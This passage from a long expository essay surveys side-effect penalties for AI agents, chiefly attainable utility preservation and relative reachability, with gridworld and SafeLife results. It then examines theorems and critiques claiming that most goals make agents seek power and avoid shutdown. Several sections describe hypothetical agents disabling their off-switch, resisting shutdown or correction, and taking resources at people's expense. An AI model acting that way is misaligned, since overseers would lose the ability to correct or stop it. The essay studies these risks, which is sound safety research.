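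Disabling the switch only increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty for losses alone would be zero and the agent would be free to avoid correction. Turner and colleagues say they count gains for this reason, since a designer can fix a bad goal only if the agent allows the correction.

The protection depends on how likely the agent thinks a shutdown is. If it puts the probability at 0.1%, disabling the switch has a scaled penalty of only 0.002. That still outweighs the benefit of surviving, which is at most 0.001. But if the switch is in the agent's way, and going through it makes the route to the goal slightly shorter, the shortcut may well be worth more than 0.002. In that case the agent breaks the switch, and the owner can no longer use it to turn the agent off.

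Counting gains as impact can also stop the robot from avoiding an accident. Suppose a heavy door is about to swing shut and trap it in a cupboard, where it could do nothing for the rest of its life. Stepping out of the way raises its attainable utilities from zero, just as disabling the switch did, so the same penalty keeps it in the cupboard. To treat the two cases differently, the robot would need to know that the switch carries out somebody's decision and the door doesn't, and its attainable utilities don't contain that information.

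### The repair kit

The room with two vases shows where AUP and relative reachability differ. Once both vases are broken, the robot can reach only one of the room's four conditions. Now suppose it can take a repair kit that would let it mend one or both vases, making all four conditions reachable again. Assume AUP has one auxiliary goal for each condition, worth 1 if the robot can ever reach that condition and 0 otherwise. Assume also that both measures average over the four conditions.

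| Action | Conditions reachable, before and after | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking both vases | 4 → 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Taking the repair kit | 1 → 4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both penalize breaking the vases. Relative reachability doesn't penalize taking the repair kit, because it counts only losses, but AUP penalizes it as heavily as breaking both vases. Most owners would want the robot to have a repair kit but not a master key. AUP penalizes taking the key more than taking the kit only if the designer picks auxiliary goals that the key helps with more.

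Apart from the treatment of gains, the two formulas are nearly the same. Krakovna and colleagues write both as

Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, Vₓ is the value of a state for some purpose x, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty. For relative reachability, each purpose is to reach one particular state, and f keeps losses and discards gains. For AUP, each purpose is an auxiliary goal, and f is the absolute value. A designer could combine these choices differently, by penalizing gains in reachability, for example, or only losses in attainable utility.

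Turner and colleagues call relative reachability a special case of AUP. This is right about the goals, but the designer must also replace the absolute value with a measure that counts only losses. And, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, the goal "be in state x" matches the reachability of x only if the agent can collect the reward for x just once per episode. Otherwise an agent that could stay in x would earn the reward at every step, while reachability counts only the first arrival.

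The freedom to choose auxiliary goals makes AUP more practical than exact relative reachability, because AUP needs only one value function per goal rather than a number for every pair of states.

### A theorem about changing one goal

Turner also proved in 2018 that if an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. Here a goal is any rule that a computer could follow to score the agent's history of actions and observations between 0 and 1.

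His proof starts from an action that makes the agent's own goal more attainable. The action must make some high-scoring observation more likely, so any other goal that gives that observation a high score becomes more attainable too. This is a little loose, because the action may also raise the chance of observations that the second goal scores badly. A quicker way to reach the same conclusion is to halve every score in the agent's own goal, which gives a different scoring rule whose attainable utility changes by half as much.

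The theorem establishes little, as its quick proof shows. A halved copy of the agent's goal isn't a different purpose in any sense that matters to the owner of a vase. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the change is. The 2018 penalty averaged over all computable goals and halved a goal's weight for each extra bit in its program, so a goal that needs a 100-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem guarantees a change for only one goal, which could have a weight that small. A designer who picks thirty auxiliary goals has no guarantee that any of them will be affected.

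The theorem rules out actions with exactly zero impact, but it doesn't show that dangerous actions get large penalties. Turner relied on instrumental convergence to argue that they do. He conjectured that a capable agent could use almost any set of auxiliary goals, even random ones, because gaining power would improve its prospects for nearly all of them. He and his colleagues later tried to prove that most goals give an agent reason to gain power.

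### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The side effects were pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person walking back and forth, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a just-rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 for completing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw that score.

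The experiments used thirty auxiliary goals, each generated by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned the attainable utilities over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. The full version of AUP also had a perfect model of the world, which it used to look up to nine steps ahead and compare the results of acting and then waiting with those of only waiting. A check mark below means that the agent behaved as well as possible. In the off-switch world, the best behavior was to fail the task, because the agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch.

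| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP without a model | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The version without a model failed in the off-switch world because it looked only one step ahead. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, so if it did nothing on the first, it could still act on the second. Waiting therefore seemed to barely reduce what it could achieve. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the values of disabling the switch at once and of waiting one step differ by only 1. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.996, the values of disabling the switch at once and of being shut down permanently differ by 250.

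The table is weaker evidence for AUP over relative reachability than it may appear. Relative reachability failed with the vase because of its baseline, and Turner and colleagues note that it passes with undiscounted reachability. They expect it would pass in all five worlds if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. Krakovna and colleagues gave both measures the same baselines in their own gridworlds and found that, with AUP's baseline, both avoided every kind of bad behaviour tested. Only the off-switch world, which Turner and colleagues designed themselves, supports using the absolute value, since counting only losses did just as well in the other four.

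The result with random goals is more surprising, because the agents protected boxes and people even though no auxiliary goal had been chosen with them in mind. In the box world, about five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together. If they didn't, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before drawing one that penalized the side effect.

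A simpler explanation works in a world of a few dozen states. Suppose that pushing the box into the corner puts half of the states out of reach. For a patient agent, the attainable utility of a random goal depends mostly on the best state the agent can still reach, and there is an even chance that the goal's best state is among those lost. With five random goals, the chance that none loses its best state is 1 in 32. If a side effect removed only one state in a thousand, that chance would be 99.5%. Random goals therefore detect the loss of many states more reliably than the loss of a few, which brings back the problem that burning a scrap of paper counted for more than breaking a vase.

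### SafeLife

SafeLife, a set of worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, provided a harder test. In that game, each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced these worlds in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) and wrote that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife a year later, in *Avoiding side effects in complex environments*.

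The agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or, in one of the four tasks, for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by how much the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode differed from what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to this score.

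SafeLife worlds have billions of states, so the agent could not have learned a separate random reward for each. The researchers had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect, and another 3.9 million learning its real task while the weight of the penalty rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared it with an agent trained with the same standard algorithm, PPO, but no penalty.

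| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the reward in only one. This is much better evidence than the gridworlds provide, because the researchers never told the agent about green cells and tuned their settings only on the first task.

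The researchers also tried a crude alternative, an agent penalized for every cell that differed from its initial value. This agent did less damage than AUP in two of the tasks but consistently earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. Its good results came in worlds where nothing changes by itself. In those worlds, counting changed cells is close to the researchers' own measure of side effects.

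AUP's benefit varied with the worlds the agent was given. In a second round of experiments on the first task, with newly drawn worlds, AUP had just over half the side effects of the agent without a penalty, compared with 28% in the first round. In the main experiments, the researchers tested each agent in the worlds it had trained in. When they gave it a new world every episode, side effects tended to increase, although AUP still had fewer than the agent without a penalty at every setting they tried. At a penalty weight of 0.5 the AUP agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

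The reason the method worked is less clear. The researchers suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so any one goal can stand in for the rest. That fits Turner's conjecture about random goals. If that were the whole explanation, adding auxiliary goals should improve the estimate, as it did in the gridworlds. But in SafeLife, the agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than the agent with one. This surprised the researchers, who could not explain it.

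The choice of the single goal also mattered. When a random formula for turning the screen into a number replaced the trained network, the agent did about as well as the agent without a penalty when removing red cells, and it only slightly reduced side effects in the other two tasks without yellow cells. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells. If almost any goal could stand in for the rest, the random formula should have done better.

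The higher rewards in two of the tasks are also puzzling, since a penalty should lower an agent's reward. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have worked partly as a training aid, by guiding the agent towards good behaviour sooner. If so, some of the benefit might have come from better learning and not from preserving attainable utility. They did not run an experiment to separate the two effects.

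The paper left several questions to later work, including how AUP performs when the agent can observe only part of its world, and what to do when there is no null action. In his thesis two years later, Turner still used the SafeLife experiments to show that AUP works beyond gridworlds, and he wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the penalty but replace the attainable utilities with scores from evaluators, such as smaller language models, so their experiments test a different quantity.

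## The argument that most goals reward power

Turner's case for random auxiliary goals rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. The same idea explains why an agent with a harmless goal might be dangerous to begin with. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some resources, such as energy, money and computing hardware, are useful for most goals.
2. Most agents would do better with more of these resources, so they will try to get them.
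3. What one agent holds, others cannot use.
4. A capable agent with almost any goal will therefore leave people less able to achieve theirs.

The loss in the conclusion is an opportunity cost, and people bear it even if the agent's goal has nothing to do with them.

### A model of resources

In their 2016 workshop paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument about resources into a mathematical model. Their model divides the world into separate regions. At each step the agent decides how to spread its resources over them, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what resources the agent has at the next step. Thorstad calls this the Regional Allocation Model in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

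In a small example with two regions, a computing centre and a forest, an agent has 10 units of energy and two days. It values only the theorems it proves in the computing centre, and each proof uses one unit. It can use 2 units on the first day to clear the forest, which supplies 5 units on the second. The agent proves 10 theorems if it leaves the forest alone and 13 if it clears it, with 8 on the first day and 5 on the second.

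The agent clears the forest even though its goal doesn't mention trees. It would leave the forest standing if clearing it used at least as much energy as it supplied, if the agent wanted only 10 theorems, or if it valued the forest at more than three theorems. A weaker preference for trees wouldn't stop it. An agent that valued only the forest might strip the computing centre for the same reason.

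*Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* says the paper proves instrumental convergence within a reasonable toy model. The proof can't show that resources are useful in the real world, because the model assumes that the agent's choices are about resources.

Even if power would help an agent, whether the agent pursues it also depends on what else it values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument therefore requires that the agent's other values don't outweigh the gain. To argue that this leads to catastrophe, one also has to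 show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, since most people want money but very few want to rule the world.

The premise that others can't use what one agent holds is true of a barrel of oil, but not of every source of power, since two agents can use the same knowledge. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping that anyone suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and don't defer to one another, because each can get the result it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

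### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

The conclusion that people become less able to achieve their goals leaves open how bad the loss is. In 2020 Turner proposed a stronger claim, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of ..."

A goal counts as aligned here if all of its best policies do what people want. The best policies are those that stay optimal as the agent cares more and more about the future. The conjecture concerns what these policies do to the world, not what the agent intends.

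Turner allows for exceptions. If the only optimal policy for a goal is to do nothing, the goal is unaligned but causes no catastrophe. An agent that values harming people for its own sake does cause a catastrophe, but not because it needs power for something else.

A reader commenting on *Human values are complicated and fragile* pointed out that the conjecture is worded more broadly than its explanation justifies. The wording is that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe, but the explanation supports only the claim that when a non-malicious goal has a catastrophic best policy, the reason is power-seeking.

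The broader claim is easier to dispute. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a badly specified objective does not necessarily lead to catastrophe, and that most published examples are benign.

An impact measure needs only the narrower claim that unaligned goals lead to catastrophe because of the power an agent gathers to pursue them. If this is true, a designer who can't find the right goal could still prevent most catastrophes by penalizing gains in power. Otherwise, an agent might cause a catastrophe while its power barely changed.

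### Power as an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues dropped the assumption that the world contains resources and asked which actions most goals reward in a Markov decision process.

They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

where E is an average over reward functions R drawn from some distribution, V_R(s) is the attainable utility of the goal R from s, and γ is the discount. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into a reward per step. Power is therefore an average of attainable utilities, the same quantities that AUP compares one goal at a time.

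Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a door on each side. The left door leads to a landing with one room, the cellar. The right door leads to a landing with two rooms, the study and the attic. Every door locks behind the robot, so it can never leave the room it finally enters. We give each place an independent random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

From the left landing the robot can only enter the cellar, whose reward is 1/2 on average, so the power of that landing is 1/2. From the right landing it can enter whichever room has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the power there is 2/3.

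The robot's best door depends on its discount. With a discount near 1, the reward for its brief stay on a landing hardly matters, so the right-hand door is optimal whenever the study or the attic has the highest reward of the three rooms. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so this happens two times in three. If only the next step counted, the robot would compare just the two landings, and each door would be optimal half the time.

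With ten rooms on the right instead of two, the power of the right landing would be 10/11, and the right door would be optimal ten times in eleven. Power also depends on how the robot can move between rooms. If, with the original two rooms, the attic were so hot that the robot had to return to the study after every visit, the right landing's power would be about 7/12 for a discount near 1, halfway between the values for one room and for two.

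Power also depends on what the agent knows. Turner and colleagues note that you would choose the winning lottery ticket under some policy, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. Their second definition replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows of, so an agent can gain power by learning, even if it stays where it is.

Like attainable utility, power changes little when a move is easy to reverse. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states differ in power by at most 1 − γ. The doors in the example lock, so one step through them can change power a lot.

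### What "most goals" means

The figure of two times in three came from assuming independent, uniform rewards. The theorems avoid that assumption by counting permutations, which are the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Take the rewards 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the three rooms in every possible order:

| Cellar | Study | Attic | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|
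| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | **Right** |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | **Right** |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | **Right** |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | **Right** |

The right door is better in four of the six cases, and the same holds for any three different numbers. Turner and colleagues say a claim is true for "most" reward functions if, whichever rewards we start with, at least as many permutations of them support the claim as contradict it.

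The first main theorem compares actions by the options they leave open. Suppose that by swapping the names of some states, we can match every course of action available after turning left with one available after turning right. In the example, we swap the two landings and swap the cellar with the study. Under the theorem, turning right then leads to at least as much power, and is optimal at least as often, for most reward functions and at every discount. The theorem also requires that the robot can't return to the corridor after turning left and has no other way to reach the places behind the two doors.

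For every reward function that makes the left door better, the swap produces one that makes the right door better, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. The functions that favour the left door therefore can't outnumber those that favour the right. The right door also leads to an extra room, the attic, so for some sets of rewards, more functions favour the right door than the left.

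Few environments contain such exact copies. The second theorem applies more widely because it depends only on where the agent can end up. It concerns agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a discount of 1. Such an agent eventually settles into one state or a repeating pattern of states. If one set of these endings contains a copy of another, then for most reward functions the agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger set.

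This means that most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid being switched off if it could otherwise reach several endings, because an agent that has been switched off stays in one state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

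The theorem doesn't cover what such an agent will do along the way. For instance, a household robot tends not to stay forever on any particular spot on the carpet, but it may well cross that spot.

Turner and colleagues give an example showing that optimal agents do not necessarily seek power. One move leads to a state from which the agent can settle in any of three places, which gives that state a power of 3/4. Another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which the agent can reach only two of those places but gets there sooner. If rewards are uniformly distributed, each of the three places is equally likely to be the best. The move towards less power is therefore optimal two times in three, because going to the state with more power would only delay the agent.

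Counting permutations is only one way to define "most." Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* counts the goals that can be described compactly. The two counts can differ, because a permutation of a simple goal may be very hard to describe. "Keep the house clean" is a short instruction, but randomly reassigning its rewards among billions of states may produce a goal with no description shorter than a full list of states and their rewards. Neither count determines what a particular agent should do. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the theorems, presents them as showing a regularity across goals, not as advice on when an agent should seek power for its own goal.

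### Agents that are not optimal

The 2021 theorems cover only optimal policies, which real systems rarely have. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this requirement and assumes instead that someone could redirect the agent by changing a setting, such as the list of rewards it receives.

A decision rule is *retargetable* from the left door to the right if, whenever its setting leads it to choose left, some permutation of that setting leads it to choose right. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n settings lead to the right door for every one that leads to the left. Among the settings that favour one door over the other, at least n/(n + 1) favour the right.

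This applies to the example, where n is 2 because we can swap the cellar's reward with either the study's or the attic's. It also settles how much the number of options matters, which the earlier paper had left open. If the right door led to 500 times as many comparable outcomes as the left, at least 500 times as many reward functions would favour it.

Many decision rules pass the test. An agent that always picks the room with the lowest reward also goes right in four of the six cases. An agent that picks at random among the rooms with a reward of at least 3 always goes right when the cellar has a reward of 0, and is otherwise equally likely to go either way. The result also covers agents that usually, but not always, choose the better outcome, and agents that draw a few outcomes at random and take the best. It doesn't cover an agent that goes left whatever the rewards are.

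Whether an agent tends to seek power also depends on what people can redirect it towards. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can start by climbing down a ladder or by making one of four other moves. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the other four moves all lead to death. If people can redirect the agent only from one immediate move to another, it tends to choose one of those four and die. If they can redirect it towards different final outcomes, it tends to climb down, because it needs to be alive to reach most of them.

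Changing an agent's reward can redirect it towards distant outcomes only if it is competent enough to reach them. DQN, an early deep-learning system for such games, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so changing its reward couldn't make it seek anything outside. A better explorer can reach a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods become easier to retarget as they improve, since a useful method should be able to train agents for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would grow with capability. They add that their results don't prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world.

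The permutation count still treats every assignment of rewards as equally relevant, but training is supposed to select some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for training by considering the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

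In the game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is always at the end of the level in training, so the agent's behavior fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" as goals. When the designers move the coin, an agent that has learned to reach the end runs past it.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Their proof has three steps:

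1. Suppose shutting down is optimal for some goal in the set. The agent visits the shutdown state only once, but if it carries on it can visit certain other states again and again. For shutdown to be optimal, its single reward must be larger than the reward for any of these other states.
2. Swap the shutdown reward with the reward for one of these states. The agent can now collect the large reward repeatedly by carrying on, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
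3. None of the states involved occurred in training. The swap therefore leaves the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and the new goal is also in the set.

If there are n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is 9. A state is suitable only if the agent's expected discounted visits to it total more than one. If the agent arrives at a state on step 30 and stays there, its discounted visits total 0.47 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 75 with a discount factor of 0.99. A more patient agent therefore has more suitable states.

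This result replaces arbitrary goals with goals that fit the agent's training, but it needs several new assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, each goal in the set must be equally likely, and rewards can't be negative. The new situation must also be so different that the agent can never return to any state it saw in training. Otherwise training would fix some of the relevant rewards, and the swaps might no longer be allowed. Krakovna and Kramar call for more work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

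### Power as a wider choice of outcomes

Tarsney gives a version of the argument in which an agent moves through a decision tree, where choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. This version doesn't depend on Markov decision processes or on agents that add up discounted rewards. At any point in the tree, the agent has a set of *lotteries* it could bring about. A lottery gives the probability of each outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of sun.

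The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function that we don't know. Tarsney represents our ignorance by drawing this function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. It treats all outcomes alike, it doesn't rule out any pattern of utilities, and it has zero probability of giving every outcome the same utility. He then compares two positions the agent could choose between, using several definitions of "more powerful":

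| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the lotteries of the other position, and more | More likely than not |
| Interiority | Those lotteries, with room to change each one in every direction | Certain, or as good as certain |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping the names of some outcomes | At least as likely as not |
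| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping the names of some outcomes | More likely than not |

The robot that takes the master key is an example of inclusion, because it can do everything it could do before and can also enter the cellar. If taking the key has no downside, the robot never does worse with it, but it does no better if its only goal is to be in the kitchen. Survival is usually an example of inclusion too, since an agent that stays alive could bring about much the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information is another example, because the agent can always ignore it.

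Interiority requires a gain that helps with every goal. Suppose that in a weak position an agent faces three equally likely outcomes and can't influence which one occurs. In a strong position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. If the agent's utilities for the outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is 0.5 in the weak position and 0.625 in the strong one. It would therefore accept up to a 20% risk of the worst outcome to move to the strong position. The acceptable risk depends on the agent's utilities, but every agent that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes would accept some. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power give gains of this kind, though he admits that this idealizes them considerably.

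Permuted inclusion lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, as the two doors in the corridor do. The price is a weaker result, which Tarsney demonstrates with three lotteries:

| Choice | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, while going up gives it only one. Swapping the names of A and B turns the "up" lottery into the first option under "down", so going down counts as more powerful. But agents that prefer A to B go up, those that prefer B to A go down, and the two preferences are equally likely, so most goals do not favour going down. The second option under "down" makes B even more likely, which matters only to agents that would have gone down anyway. Permuted interiority restores the tendency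 towards more power because it requires the more powerful position to offer improvements in every direction.

### What arbitrary auxiliary goals should register

If power is useful for most goals, a designer can use almost any auxiliary goals to check for power. A comment on *Human values are complicated and fragile* notes that this check doesn't require locating a human in the agent's environment.

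Tarsney's results suggest how many auxiliary goals the designer would need. If an action increases power in the sense of interiority, every auxiliary goal that isn't indifferent between all outcomes becomes more attainable, so one goal is enough in principle to detect the increase, though the change may be small. If an action increases power only in the sense of inclusion, only some goals become more attainable. Using several random goals lowers the chance of missing such an increase, which fits the gridworld tests in which about five were enough.

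However, a penalty on changes in attainable utility doesn't measure only power. Suppose the null action takes the robot to the cellar permanently, and some other action takes it through a different door. The auxiliary goals are random rewards, as before, and the discount factor is near 1. The penalty is the average size of the change in attainable utility, measured as reward per step.

| Where the other door leads | Change in power | Share of goals that become more attainable | Average penalty |
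|---|---|---|---|
| One different room | 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| A choice of two rooms | 0.17 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| A choice of ten rooms | 0.41 | 10/11 | 0.42 |

The average penalty can't be smaller than the change in power, so a large gain in power leads to a substantial penalty. But the robot gets the same penalty for gaining a choice of two rooms as for ending up in a different room, which gives it no extra power. The gains and losses in the first row would cancel exactly if AUP averaged the signed changes instead of their absolute values.

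A designer who wanted to measure only power could average the attainable utilities over all the goals first, and then compare the two averages. That would give the second column of the table. It would also assign no penalty to a permanent change that left the average the same, even if the robot could no longer reach the room its owner cared about.

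## Objections to the convergence argument, and the replies

Critics of the convergence argument mostly accept that power would help with most goals. They doubt that this predicts what an AI system will do, and doubt even more that it predicts a catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity.

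The theorems about Markov decision processes establish that power helps an agent. They also support the claim that an agent will pursue power, but only if it cares about nothing except maximizing a reward. The models contain no people, so the theorems have no direct bearing on whether an agent would disempower humanity.

Ordinary power-seeking is very different from the catastrophic kind. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a country, for example, may seek power without destroying its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

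Defenders of the convergence argument often add that AI systems will have bad goals. Thorstad replies that a slightly bad goal isn't enough. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the AI barely minds disempowering people, or wants something else so much that it judges the gain to outweigh any harm to them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that is ordered to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same order to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would consider giving people tumours. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that modern systems understand instructions too well for us to assume they would make such a mistake. The exchange shows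 that a system can recognize an atrocity without a formal definition of every human value. It is weaker evidence of how a system would behave, because a system can describe the right action and still take a different one.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in environments with a certain structure. They then conjectured that optimal agents tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad objects that the proof and the conjecture concern different behaviors. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why the AI would try to take over.

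He considers two ways to fill the gap and objects to both. The first is that an agent might keep its options open by taking every resource it can, which would also stop people from interfering. He objects that getting rid of people closes some options too, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent may like having options without wanting them above everything else. The second is that power in the theorems' sense might already be dangerous. But an agent gains this kind of power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which may be harmless ones such as saving the whales.

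Thorstad is right about the conjecture, which Turner and colleagues stated without much argument. But resistance to shutdown can still be harmful, because a whale-saving robot that resists correction will keep whatever mistakes its designer made.

### Dreamland

The theorems work by counting options, so Thorstad asks what would happen if a designer supplied a large number of harmless ones.

In the corridor example, the cellar behind the left door can stand for shutdown. The right door, which leads to the study and the attic, is better two times in three. If we replace the cellar with three connected rooms, the robot counts sheep in one, goats in another and ducks in the last, and it can move freely between them but never get out. With a discount near 1, the left door is now better whenever one of these three rooms has the highest reward of the five, which happens three times in five. The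 power of the left landing rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while that of the right landing stays at 2/3.

Thorstad calls such a place Dreamland and adds a large one to an example from Turner and colleagues' paper. Their theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland and staying there. If this is a real prediction, designers can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. A defender may reply that any sophisticated agent would see counting sheep and counting goats as much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with that answer, but it undermines the original argument, which relied on counting states to predict that agents avoid shutdown.

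The result depends heavily on which states the agent regards as alike. Suppose that the rooms on each side either have independent random rewards or all share one random reward. The chance that the left door is better is then as follows:

| | Study and attic have separate rewards | Study and attic share a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rooms have separate rewards | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| Counting rooms share a reward | 1/3 | 1/2 |

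Relative reachability had the same weakness when burning a scrap of paper counted for more than breaking a vase.

A defender can also answer that an agent outside Dreamland could count sheep too. A computer can presumably do anything outside that it can do in confinement, so the outside world contains a copy of Dreamland and much more, and the count again favours staying out. This is a good answer as long as Dreamland doesn't offer a better computer than the agent could find elsewhere. But it still relies on someone judging which states are copies of one another, and the theorems don't provide a way to judge that in the real world.

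### The values an agent might have had

An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2 will choose to shut down if it can. Many rearrangements, or permutations, of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad therefore calls facts about permutations "motivationally inert".

One could reply that the agent is lucky to have safe values, because slightly different training might have given it one of the rearrangements. Thorstad tests this idea on himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he would be a robber if the numbers were swapped. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, three quarters of the ways to rearrange the four numbers would rank a crime first, up from half with two options. But the extra options hardly make him more likely to have become a criminal,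 because people don't get their values by shuffling numbers among outcomes. He expects that a superintelligent AI with reasonable, if imperfect, training wouldn't either.

Turner had a partial answer for people who think training favours simple goals. If a short program computes a goal for which seeking power isn't optimal, adding an instruction that swaps some of the outcomes gives a slightly longer program that computes a goal for which it is. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability and the swap takes ten bits, the goals for which seeking power is optimal are together at least 1/1024 as likely as the others. Turner thought their true share was probably much higher. A one-in-a-thousand chance would matter a great deal for an AI capable of disempowering humanity, but it is too small to count as a tendency to seek power.

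Krakovna and Kramar's theorem meets more of the objection, because it covers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. If training included old ladies and the agent always helped them, goals better served by robbing them are excluded. The theorem still assumes that the remaining goals are equally likely, so Thorstad's objection applies to any behaviour that training didn't determine. How a system extends what it learned to new situations depends on that system and its training, and can't be worked out by counting permutations.

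### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent could want anything. He calls the agent Sia and gives her an independent random value for each way the world could turn out, with the same average for every outcome. He then asks what she is likely to do.

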